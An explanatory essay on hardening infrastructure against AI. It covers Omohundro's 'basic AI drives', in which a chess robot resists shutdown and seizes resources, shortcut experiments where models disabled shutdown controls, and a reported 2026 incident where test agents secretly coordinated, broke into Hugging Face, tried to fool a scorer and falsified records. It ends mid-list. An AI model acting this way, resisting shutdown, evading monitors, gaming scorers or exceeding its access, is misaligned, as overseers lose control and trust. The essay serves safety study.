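# Defensive acceleration and the earlier proposals to harden infrastructure against AI

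## What it means to harden the world against AI

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a programme for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023. The "d" stands for defence, and also for decentralisation, democracy and differential. Much of the idea is older than the name. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems pursuing almost any goal would protect themselves and seize resources, and he later proposed securing the world's infrastructure against them. Others made related proposals before and after him. All of them wanted to make the world harder to damage, whether or not AI itself became safer.

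People can protect against a dangerous AI by changing the AI itself or by hardening the world around it. Developers do the first by choosing the AI's goals and training it, and if they do that well enough there is nothing to defend against. Hardening leaves the AI as it is and tries to ensure that a bad one can do little harm, by protecting the software that runs hospitals and power stations, the laboratories that make DNA to order, supply chains, and the news that shapes public opinion. Omohundro (2013) dealt with both in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, asking for very careful design of AI systems and warning that existing computing infrastructure would be vulnerable to badly designed ones. A mistake in training affects every copy of a model at once, while a repaired hospital computer stays repaired whichever model attacks it.

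### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that even an AI with a harmless goal might attack something, because of tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives, and his standard example is a robot that plays chess.

The version in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) starts from a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how well it serves the goal. The robot's score goes up only when it wins a game against a good player. The robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' scores, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

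People worried about robots are often told that someone can always unplug them, but a robot built to win chess games may have reason to prevent this. In a hypothetical case, the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it stays on and none if someone unplugs it now, and it estimates a one in ten chance of being unplugged. Its expected score is 900. Barricading the socket would take five games' worth of time and remove the risk, raising the score to 995, so the robot barricades the socket. It does this to win more games, not because it fears death. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the same calculation favours killing the roboticist, because the utility function includes no penalty for murder.

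The chess robot also has reason to acquire resources. More computing power improves its play, and money buys chess books and tutors, so it benefits from breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also has reason to copy itself in case the original is lost. It resists attempts to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Replacing chess with almost any other goal gives much the same result. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, also applied the reasoning to companies, committees and insect hives, and made exceptions only for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later refined the idea and named it instrumental convergence. He argued that some means serve so many goals that an intelligent agent can be expected to pursue them even when its goals are unknown.

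### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to a robot that chooses actions by their consequences and has a model of the world that includes its own plug. It does not apply to an ordinary chess program, which searches board positions and has no representation of the computer it runs on.

Omohundro expected AI systems to become planners because a system able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, burning fuel without getting anywhere better. Omohundro argued that a system that kept removing such inconsistencies would, in the limit, become an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue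 power by default?*, also models agents this way, but calls it a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must produce such agents.

The robot's goal also has to be very bare, and this requirement raises the main doubt. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can be useful for a goal without the agent being likely to pursue it, because agents have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that a case for catastrophe has to show that many AI agents would want power badly enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar objection about self-preservation: staying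 switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

Even a single simple goal can block the drives if it has a natural end. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would delay its goal. He also considers the case where we know nothing about an AI's desires and treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He finds no reason to think this AI is more likely than not to choose survival or more resources, but he does find a bias towards keeping its present desires and another towards acts that leave more choices open later.

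Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, get a much stronger result than Gallow. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent can gather resources in one region and use them in another. An agent that does not care what happens in a region will generally take its resources, because in the model extra resources never hurt and often help. Much of the difference between the two results comes from the models' assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider resources that yield at least as much as the agent uses to gather them, and Gallow makes no such general assumption. Tarsney's position is between the two. He sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, since without knowing what an agent wants one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. The claim predicts more about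 agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. But a chat answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with tools and a deadline.

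In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested that more directly. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling the controls about to shut the machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the researchers blocked the official route, the count rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that the stakes were critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, the models took it less often if the researchers had made it useless.

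That is roughly the pattern one would expect from Omohundro's reasoning, in a mild and infrequent form. The tasks were short, though, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

The case for hardening depends only partly on this dispute. Relying on good behaviour alone works only if practically every powerful AI behaves well, so hardening is justified if even a few do not, or if one person builds the chess robot on purpose. If the sceptics are right, an AI is less likely to attack on its own account, but human attackers remain a threat.

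### Hardening and the offence-defence balance

Hardening means changing computers, buildings, supply chains or institutions so that attacks on them fail or do little damage, whoever the attacker is. For example, someone who keeps a backup of the family photographs in another building has protected them against burglary, ransomware and fire without having to predict which will happen.

Software that does what its authors intended is another case. Omohundro (2013), in *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable*, recalls the $500 million Ariane 5 rocket that exploded in 1996 because its software tried to squeeze a 64-bit number into 16 bits, and the radiotherapy software in Panama City that miscalculated doses for 28 patients, at least eight of whom died. Nobody attacked either system. Still, an attacker can go looking for the kind of flaw that kills by accident, and one repair deals with both. (The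 chess robot would reach similar conclusions about itself: Omohundro expects such systems to store their data redundantly, scatter it across different places and defend against intruders.)

How much protection hardening gives depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack something with those needed to defend it, given the technology of the day. New tools can shift this balance. A heavy steel bicycle lock can hold off a thief with hand tools for a good while, but a thief with a cordless angle grinder gets through the same lock far sooner. A technology, or a whole world, is defence-favouring when protecting something takes fewer resources than attacking it. Attempts to shift the balance towards defence are ancient. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school in China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of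 defensive warfare and helped cities under attack in order to make aggressive war impractical.

Differential technology development applies the same thinking to timing. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. Nielsen (2024) traces the term, in a slightly different form, to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take climate change as their familiar case, where getting low-emission technologies into use early limits the harm from other ways of making energy. They distinguish three sorts of protective technology:

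- Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, as carbon capture does at a power station.
- Substitutes make it unnecessary, as solar panels can.
- Defensive technologies leave it alone and protect people from its effects, as a sea wall does.

Careful training of an AI belongs with the carbon capture, and hardening with the sea wall.

Sandberg gives a historical example of why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Little required long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and the reverse order would have spared the Americas massive pandemics. But someone has to foresee the danger and be able to change the timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

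Delaying or banning the dangerous technology can also open the gap, but this is restriction rather than hardening. A blast-resistant wall protects a building from anyone with a bomb, while a licensing scheme for explosives tries to control who can make one. Sandberg reviews a long list of bans, none of them completely effective, and finds that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces the ban. Controls on nuclear materials have worked fairly well, but American export controls on encryption in the 1990s worked badly because code is easy to carry across a border.

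AI falls between those two cases. Training the largest models takes data centres that are hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that people can copy like any other. This is a large part of the appeal of hardening, which still does some good after a restriction has failed. It is also why some people who doubt that defences can keep up have argued for global surveillance instead.

### Three attackers

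An attacker in a hardened world might be a human criminal or a hostile state, a human using AI, or an AI acting on its own. The same software repairs obstruct all of them, but they differ in their resources and in what might deter them.

Criminals and states have a limited number of skilled people and something to lose, so a defence only has to make an attack not worth the effort and risk. A burglar who fears arrest, for example, will usually pass over a well-protected house for an easier one.

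A criminal with a capable AI has the same motives as before but can do far more work. A fraudster who once wrote to fifty people a day can write to more than a million, in their own languages and with details from their lives. Training an AI to follow its user's instructions does not prevent this, because the user is the criminal. AI also lets defenders do more work, and which side gains more probably varies a good deal between tasks such as finding flaws in software and making a new biological virus.

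Omohundro considers an AI acting on its own, called self-interested AI here. Such an AI protects itself and gathers resources because doing so serves its goal, whatever the goal is. The threat of prison would not deter it, and it may survive the loss of any one machine if it has copies elsewhere. It might still respond to incentives. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades and cooperates as long as this brings in more than taking things by force. Hardening increases the resources needed to use force, so on their account it should make trade the better option more often. How often trade is better depends on how much more capable the AI is than the people who built the defences.

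Omohundro gave a reason for pessimism on that point in his 2008 talk. Programmers might put barriers around an AI's code to stop it from rewriting itself, but he thought a sufficiently intelligent system would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". His remedy at the time was to design the AI carefully. The same problem applies to physical barriers, such as a wall around a power station, and by 2013 he was looking for kinds of protection that an AI could not get around.

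### The proposals in order

- 1986: The engineer Eric Drexler proposes active shields, deployed networks of defensive systems that detect and stop attacks automatically.
- 2008 to 2014: Omohundro describes the basic AI drives and goes on to propose ways of securing infrastructure against systems that have them.
- 2017: Researchers at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that Drexler co-founded, make the case for decentralised defence, which people and communities can run and check themselves.
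- 2023: Buterin publishes his essay on defensive acceleration.
- 2025: Buterin adds legal liability and the option of a soft pause, a temporary cut of 90 to 99 per cent in the world's available large-scale computing power.
- 2026: Supporters and critics are still arguing over whether a hardened world could resist a superintelligence, and over how much of it mathematical proof could secure.

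## Omohundro's proposals to secure infrastructure, 2008 to 2014

In March 2008 Omohundro gave two talks, sixteen days apart, on how self-improving AI systems would behave. He ended the first, on the basic AI drives, by urging people to build such systems very carefully and to give them human values as well as intelligence. He offered no advice about the computers, banks and power stations that a badly built system might attack. By 2014 he wanted to use AI to rebuild much of that infrastructure.

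### When the advice changed

Dated posts on Self-Aware Systems, the website of Omohundro's company, show how his proposals developed. In the other March 2008 talk, on AI and human morality, he worried that powerful new tools would tempt one side in a conflict to strike first, and he called for a cooperative "social infrastructure" to prevent it. He meant institutions, modeled on the United States Constitution with its separation of powers.

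In 2009 Omohundro proposed social contracts that would bind even AI systems not designed to cooperate. The proposal assumed that some designers would fail to make their systems cooperative, and it needed a reason for a strong system to leave a weaker one alone. He looked for that reason in computer science, where most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems are far easier to set than to solve. A weak system might therefore make its workings so complicated that a stronger one would waste its resources trying to predict them. Omohundro called the resulting stand-off "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought that both sides would prefer peace.

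Omohundro added computers to his plan in 2011. In an April interview on Self-Aware Systems, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked him about an "AI Nanny", a system of roughly human ability that would watch everything people do and stop anything extraordinarily dangerous. Omohundro agreed that the world would need a "global immune system" against harm from biotechnology and nanotechnology. He said the difficulty was making it strong enough to protect people without making it a danger itself. He preferred many different systems that check one another, because a design mistake in a single controller might quickly become irreversible.

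In an interview published that July, he called existing computing and communications infrastructure incredibly insecure and said that one of the first jobs for safe AI would be to help design something better. According to a conference talk abstract posted the same month, early safe AI systems would design secure hardware and software for the world, probably including an immune system against accidents and malicious systems. So his focus shifted from the AI to its surroundings in 2011, and he developed the idea in his papers of 2012 to 2014.

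Omohundro posted *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* in March 2012 and gave a longer version of the argument that December (Omohundro, 2012, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*). A preprint followed in February 2013, with seven blog posts drawn from it, and a journal published the final paper in 2014. In *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, Omohundro (2014) reported that it had become the journal's most downloaded paper ever and that most of the press coverage had concentrated on the dangers.

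### From competition to vulnerable software

The 2014 paper's argument starts with speed. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, pointed out that requiring a person to approve each new decision slows it to a human pace. High-frequency traders compete over milliseconds, and in missile defence a delay can be deadly. Companies and armies that let systems act without human approval gain an advantage over those that do not. He cited two reports. In 2010 the US Air Force predicted that humans would be the weakest link in many systems by 2030, and in 2011 the Defense Department gave full autonomy as the ultimate goal for ground-based weapons.

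Omohundro had come across a proposal for programs that would rent out storage or computing power, take payment in bitcoin, and hire people online for jobs the programs could not do. If one such program makes a profit, its owner can cheaply run many more copies, which adds to the pressure. In 2013 he expected very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so", which was a fairly good guess.

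Omohundro then had to show that designers would build the kind of system that acquires the drives. His 2013 paper uses Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, as an example. Each interception takes two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. Stopping every rocket is therefore a poor goal. The control software has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of preventing it, so it needs a utility function. Because lives depend on the result, the designers will make the software's choices as consistent as they can.

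However, perfect consistency would take too much computation to achieve. A fully rational system would have to calculate the expected utility of every possible course of action, allowing for everything it might observe as a result. With S possible observations and A possible actions at each of N moments, this requires roughly N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps. If S, A and N are all 10, that is 10²¹ steps.

Real systems have to approximate, and Omohundro argues that they will still have the drives. As computing power grows, the best design it can support changes from a set of reflexes to a system that learns, then to one that plans, and eventually to one that redesigns itself. He adds that weaker systems will be driven to gather resources until they can act fully on their motives. This is the least convincing step in the argument, because a system too simple to plan can't plan its own improvement, so somebody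 has to build the first planner. But the competition he described gives plenty of people a reason to build one.

A planner with a simple goal behaves like Omohundro's chess robot, which he compared to a human sociopath fixated on chess. He used the comparison to show why good design would not be enough. By the estimates he quotes, sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes, yet laws and their enforcement usually keep them from doing harm. He wanted people to build AI systems with cooperative goals and to create a legal and enforcement structure for systems that lack them.

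Software is the weak point in any such structure. Besides the rocket and the radiotherapy machine, Omohundro cites the blackout of 14 August 2003, the largest in US history, which affected 50 million people and cost $6 billion. He blames General Electric's alarm software, which had a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. This was only one of the causes. Overgrown trees had also brought down power lines, and operators didn't notice in time because the alarm had failed. Flawless software would have helped a great deal, but it would not have kept the trees off the lines.

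Omohundro thought autonomous systems might find subtler holes in software than human attackers can. In 2012 the most popular programming language was C, which is notorious for memory errors that attackers can exploit. He expected harmful autonomous systems with access to the internet of the day to cause enormous damage, and even more once software controlled robots and laboratories. He concluded that the world's computing infrastructure had to be rebuilt to withstand them.

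### Limits backed by proof

Omohundro had already tried to design a harmless AI by choosing its goals. In the March 2008 morality talk, transcribed on Self-Aware Systems, he imagined a chess program that values running on one particular machine for one year, playing the world champion, and then switching itself off. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that when the year ends, the program cannot be certain that a year has really passed, or that its opponent was the champion and not an impostor. Switching off too early would be a disaster by its own scoring, so it has a reason to keep checking, perhaps using a great many resources. Omohundro considered giving the program no credit in any world that differs from the one its designers had in mind, but then it would have a reason to avoid finding out which world it was in, and he left the problem unsolved.

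Five years later he proposed limits that hold whatever the program wants. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, recommended formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the hardware and its software and then prove, with a computer checking each step, that a program running there will obey a stated rule. Early systems should provably:

- run only on specified hardware;
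- use only specified resources;
- shut down reliably in specified conditions;
- improve themselves only in ways that keep these limits in place.

As a fallback, a system would shut itself down if any condition in its environment left a tightly specified range. A proof that the machine stops after a year would also hold for the 2008 chess program, however uncertain its estimate of the date.

Omohundro acknowledged that the proofs in this plan apply only to a model of the machine, and that a system with a motive to break its limits would search for places where the real machine differs from the model. Cryptographers know this problem well. Researchers had recently extracted a secret key from a program that was supposed to be isolated from theirs, because the two shared hardware. Omohundro also cited a trick by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, involving the compiler, the program that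 turns source code into machine code. Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code, so a correct proof about the source code would miss it.

Omohundro proposed verifying every layer of a system, starting with the proof checkers, which are short enough for people to check directly. For physical equipment, he hoped only to put a strict bound on the probability of failure, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. Redundancy reduces that probability. The Univac I, an early computer, for example, did every calculation on two separate units and compared the answers.

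He therefore wanted systems to have both proven limits and the goal of obeying them. A system with only the goal may fail to find actions that comply, or may understand shutting down differently from its designers. With proof alone, a capable opponent would still look for gaps. So his 2008 advice still stood in 2014, with hardening added. He put more weight on proof in a 2023 paper with the physicist Max Tegmark.

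### Harmful systems and how to detect them

Proven limits do not help against a system whose builder leaves them out, and Omohundro thought such systems would be easy to make. Once the design of a powerful AI is widely available, someone can make a harmful version by slightly changing its utility function. He sorted harmful systems into seven categories, from the sloppy, which somebody meant to be safe, to the "sadoprolific", which create as many other systems as possible to thwart those systems' goals. Harmful systems also have an advantage because they use no resources to stay within limits, so safe systems need more resources to match them.

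The offence-defence balance therefore puts defenders at a disadvantage from the start. Omohundro proposed that they compensate by acting early. People can prevent a harmful system from being created, catch it soon after someone switches it on, or fight it after it has gained resources. He compared such a system to a forest fire, which is fairly easy to put out at the start but may be impossible to contain once it has grown.

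For the late stage, Omohundro sketched a theory of conflict between machines. In it, an attacker with a large enough multiple of the defender's resources wins, because it can assign an overwhelming force to each small part of the defender. Below that multiple, the defender may survive for a long time against a stronger opponent. This is the most hopeful part of the argument for hardening, since a defender would not have to match a superior AI to survive. But Omohundro gives no figure for the multiple, saying only that it will be important to find out. Without it, nobody can tell whether a given attacker has enough resources to be sure of winning.

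Bargaining might sometimes replace fighting. Omohundro credited Bostrom with the idea that even an AI bent only on destruction could be open to a deal. If it is unsure of its own survival, it might agree to leave a protected zone alone in exchange for a better chance of destroying some things. Omohundro thought such a deal would be very dangerous for both parties. Each would need strong assurance that the other would keep to the terms, and to provide it he suggested formal proofs about the software that carries out the agreement.

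A closely related technology is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. Self-Aware Systems' page *Positive Intelligent Technologies* lists a paper called *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*. On the same page, Omohundro counts decentralised technologies, along with the internet and social media, among the things now extending cooperation to all of humanity. Buterin was working in the same field, because Ethereum runs smart contracts, but this does not show that either man influenced the other.

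In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) wanted to detect dangerous systems before anyone deploys them. He admitted that this "suggests the need for pervasive surveillance", which people would have to balance against freedom. He hoped that intelligent systems could make a compromise possible by detecting only precisely specified kinds of dangerous behaviour and provably keeping everything else private.

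He did not name a method for this, but one candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner of a data centre might prove that no job run there exceeded a legal size limit without disclosing what the jobs were. The proof would cover only the jobs that the owner had declared, and would be no use against a data centre that nobody knew about. Such monitoring also depends on a good list of dangerous behaviours, because a monitor that checks only for listed dangers will miss any others, and somebody has to be trusted to write the list.

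### The scaffolding strategy

Omohundro thought that designing infrastructure to withstand powerful AI would probably take powerful AI, so the tools for solving the problem might cause it. To avoid this, he proposed the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". He took the image from the stone arch, which is stable when complete but unstable when half built. Ancient builders put up a wooden form, laid the stones over it, and removed the wood when the arch could stand by itself.

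In the same way, people would begin with an AI that is provably safe because it is tightly limited. It would help them model human values and forms of government, and construct safety proofs for a more powerful, less limited successor. That successor would then help build the next one. In his 2011 conference abstract on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro proposed that the first systems also design secure hardware and the global immune system.

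The plan is attractive because it lets people build useful systems before settling what human values are, and gives them better tools at each stage than they had at the one before. It also leaves the hardest question until last. The plan removes the limits as the systems advance, so safety eventually depends on whether the final systems have good goals. Omohundro started with that problem in 2008, but under the plan people would have had more time and more help before they faced it.

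A larger difficulty is that Omohundro asks builders to accept slower and weaker systems for several generations, while his first premise is that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and will therefore produce dangerous autonomous systems. He acknowledged part of this drawback in a January 2012 article on Self-Aware Systems, writing that tightly limited systems cannot respond creatively to unexpected situations and will be less powerful than freer ones. A company that skips the scaffolding would therefore get ahead, at least for a while. In one of the 2011 interviews he said he would prefer slow development, but he did not explain there or in the 2013 posts how to persuade or force rivals to wait.

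Omohundro continued to call for provably correct and secure software after 2014. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he described current computing infrastructure as "woefully inadequate" for the challenge.

### The chess robot, drive by drive

The January 2012 article on Self-Aware Systems matches safeguards to several of the drives, and Omohundro's list of provable limits adds more. The table applies these safeguards to the chess robot. The last column shows what protection would remain if someone built the robot without any of them and only a hardened world could stop it.

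| Drive | What the chess robot would try | Safeguard built into the robot | Protection if the builder leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Block the socket, then stop the roboticist for good | It places a high value on shutting down in specified circumstances, with a proof that it will | Enforcement systems strong enough to switch it off |
| Keeping its goal | Resist anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well | Concern for other people, present from the very beginning | None, because nothing outside the robot gives it better goals |
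| Replication | Copy itself to other machines | Proof that it runs only on specified hardware | Secure computers that reject the copies |
| Gathering resources | Break into computers and rob banks | It places a low value on anything outside a fixed pool, with a proof that it stays inside | Verified software in banks and data centres |
| Efficiency | Speed up its chess search | Human approval for changes to its code | Little needed while it stays on its own machine |
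| Self-improvement | Redesign its software and hardware | Human approval, with a proven limit on self-modification | Early detection, before it outgrows the defences |

Omohundro explains in the same article why bans on behavior such as theft tend to fail. Suppose the designers give the robot a revulsion to being within ten feet of a cash machine, to stop it from robbing the customers. It still needs money for chess books, so it robs them from farther away. If the designers forbid it to take things by force, it hires somebody else to do so. A fixed pool of resources describes what the robot may do, which is much easier than listing everything it must not do.

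Most of his safeguards, listed in the third column, are part of designing the AI carefully, so they give no protection against a careless or malicious builder. Those in the fourth column do not depend on the builder, but several require defenders to notice the robot in time and overpower it. Secure software comes closest to giving protection without defenders having to act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

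In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The three outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

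OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

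The investigators also established the agents' motive from the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, which the test's designers had not intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. But they had inferred from a published description of the test that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some thought that Hugging Face might hold clues.

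Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents prioritized understanding the scorer over stealing answers. The agents wrongly expected a check that OpenAI was not running, and they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

Much of this resembles the drives Omohundro described. He had listed spying and breaking in among the ways a system would acquire information that serves its goal. The agents took information, access and other people's computing power because these might raise a score, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. One of the main coordinators also appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the test, as one would expect of an agent that wants access only as a means.

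The agents' behavior matches Omohundro's prediction of self-protection less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances, and some of these crashed or ended their own runs while passing useful information to the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to take part. Omohundro had foreseen that losing one copy matters less when there are many, but he still expected copies to preserve themselves in most cases, since each can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Some volunteers had little to lose because they believed the scorer would reject their answers anyway. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help strangers improve theirs.

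Training may explain that better. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had sometimes been trained to work with other agents, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another. Training that rewards passing scores could also explain why they tried so hard to pass tasks they had recognized as impossible. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover this. In the shortcut experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two models accounted for most of the violations, which also suggests that much depends on how a developer trains a particular model.

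The two explanations are compatible, because Omohundro takes a goal as given and predicts how an agent will pursue it, while training supplies the goal. On the evidence so far, training probably made these agents intent on a passing score and inclined to help each other. Omohundro's reasoning then explains why they looked for information and access where they had no legitimate reason to look. The incident gives much less support to his stronger claim that almost any goal would lead to the same behaviour, because nearly all the agents were copies of two models from one company, and they were all doing one kind of task, which was itself hacking.

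Conclusions about the motive also call for caution. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Even so, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

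The incident supports the infrastructure half of Omohundro's argument better than the other half. The agents could communicate because they shared an internal service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had assumed the agents were isolated but had not proved it, and this is the kind of limit Omohundro wanted engineers to verify. Verified software would not have been enough, however, because some of the access to Hugging Face came from login credentials that people had left exposed.

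Detection went much as the forest fire comparison would suggest. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' activity overloaded the shared service on 4 July, which alerted OpenAI's security staff. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the service, which erased the messages on it, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, new agents were communicating again. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July, but OpenAI says that agents compromised more of its own systems after that date.

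The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, though all those the investigators found were small trials. Omohundro's plan for early detection relies on somebody watching what AI systems do, and he did not discuss what happens when the systems can edit the evidence.

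## The Foresight Institute's case for decentralised defence

Omohundro wanted somebody to watch for dangerous AI systems and overpower them, but he never settled who. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) proposed that no single body should do it. They wrote the paper for a colloquium on catastrophic risks at UCLA that year, and the Foresight Institute posted its own edition in November 2018, five years before Buterin's essay. Christine Peterson had founded the institute with Eric Drexler, and the proposal starts from one of his ideas.

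### Drexler's active shield

Drexler's main worry was nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) expected engineers to build assemblers, machines that put objects together atom by atom, and some assemblers would be able to copy themselves. One that escaped could multiply and spread. It would also be much easier to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system, so it would arrive before the defence did.

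Part of Drexler's answer was design-ahead. Engineers can simulate a molecular machine on a computer long before they have the tools to make it, so defenders can have their designs ready. He did not think this would completely remove the delay, because people would still need assemblers to build the defences. He therefore added ways to gain time, such as assemblers that stop after making a fixed number of copies. He also imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair, that burns its contents if anyone tries to open it. Hobbyists and engineers could use these laboratories to test defensive machines against dangerous ones without risk to anyone outside.

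The designs that won would become active shields, which Drexler compared to white blood cells. He thought they could succeed because defenders usually have prepared positions, local knowledge and allies, and because living things have held off viruses and bacteria for a billion years.

But Drexler thought the result of an open arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict. He expected a "leading force", probably under the control of one or more governments, to develop assemblers first and gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time. If it doubted that it would win such a race, it would probably use this advantage to stop its opponents from catching up. The shield would then have to defend only against what attackers could gather in secret. Drexler considered worldwide policing by anything like a modern government roughly as dangerous as the machines, yet his plan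 began with one dominant power. Peterson and her co-authors kept the idea of a shield but tried to avoid relying on a dominant power.

### Cyber attack as the smaller problem

Peterson and colleagues argue that a world safe against artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task, would already be safe against cyber attack. An AGI could carry out any attack that a human hacker can, so a defence that stops the AGI would also stop the hacker. They argue similarly that a world safe against advanced nanotechnology would be safe against biological weapons.

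Confining the first AGI would not be enough, in their view, because knowledge of how to build one would spread and somebody would release another. The only limits on that AGI would then be the rules that other systems enforce, and those rules would be worthless if it could break into the computers enforcing them.

On the authors' account, secure computers are necessary but not sufficient, because a world safe against hackers might still lose to an AGI that bribes or persuades people. Bostrom had warned that even an AI on a secure, isolated machine might persuade its handlers to let it out. The authors replied that they did not think people were that gullible, and suggested experiments to check. This is a weak reply to a serious objection, because a handler who is allowed to release the AI can bypass even the best technical security.

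The argument does help to set priorities. The paper's most urgent recommendation is to rebuild the software of the US electricity grid, which would be worth doing even if nobody ever built an AGI. The insurer Lloyd's had estimated that an attack on the grid could cause up to $1 trillion in damage.

Peterson and colleagues also disagreed with Bostrom about goals. He feared that the first AGI might suddenly take over, so he wanted its designers to give it exactly the right goal. They answered that designers with that much control could instead prevent the takeover by giving many parties their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. They pointed out that civilisation already copes with companies and states, which are far more capable than any individual. Their model was the US Constitution, whose framers tried above all to avoid tyranny.

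Companies and states, however, consist of people and work at a human pace. The plan also requires AIs with different goals. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents that began cooperating were copies of one model, so a world with billions of AIs could still have only a few independent ones.

Even a working balance among AIs would not guarantee people a place in it. The authors expected human labour to lose most of its economic value, so people who owned no capital would have nothing to trade. They revived Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trusts would release most of each share gradually, because few people have experience managing a fortune.

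### Three kinds of monitoring

Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons programmes from satellites, but a biological weapon may need only a small laboratory and a few people. The equipment also has ordinary uses. Peterson and colleagues thought that preventing such attacks would take about as much monitoring as a surveillance state does, and they cited Omohundro's 2014 paper on how hard it would be to find an acceptable level. They distinguished three kinds:

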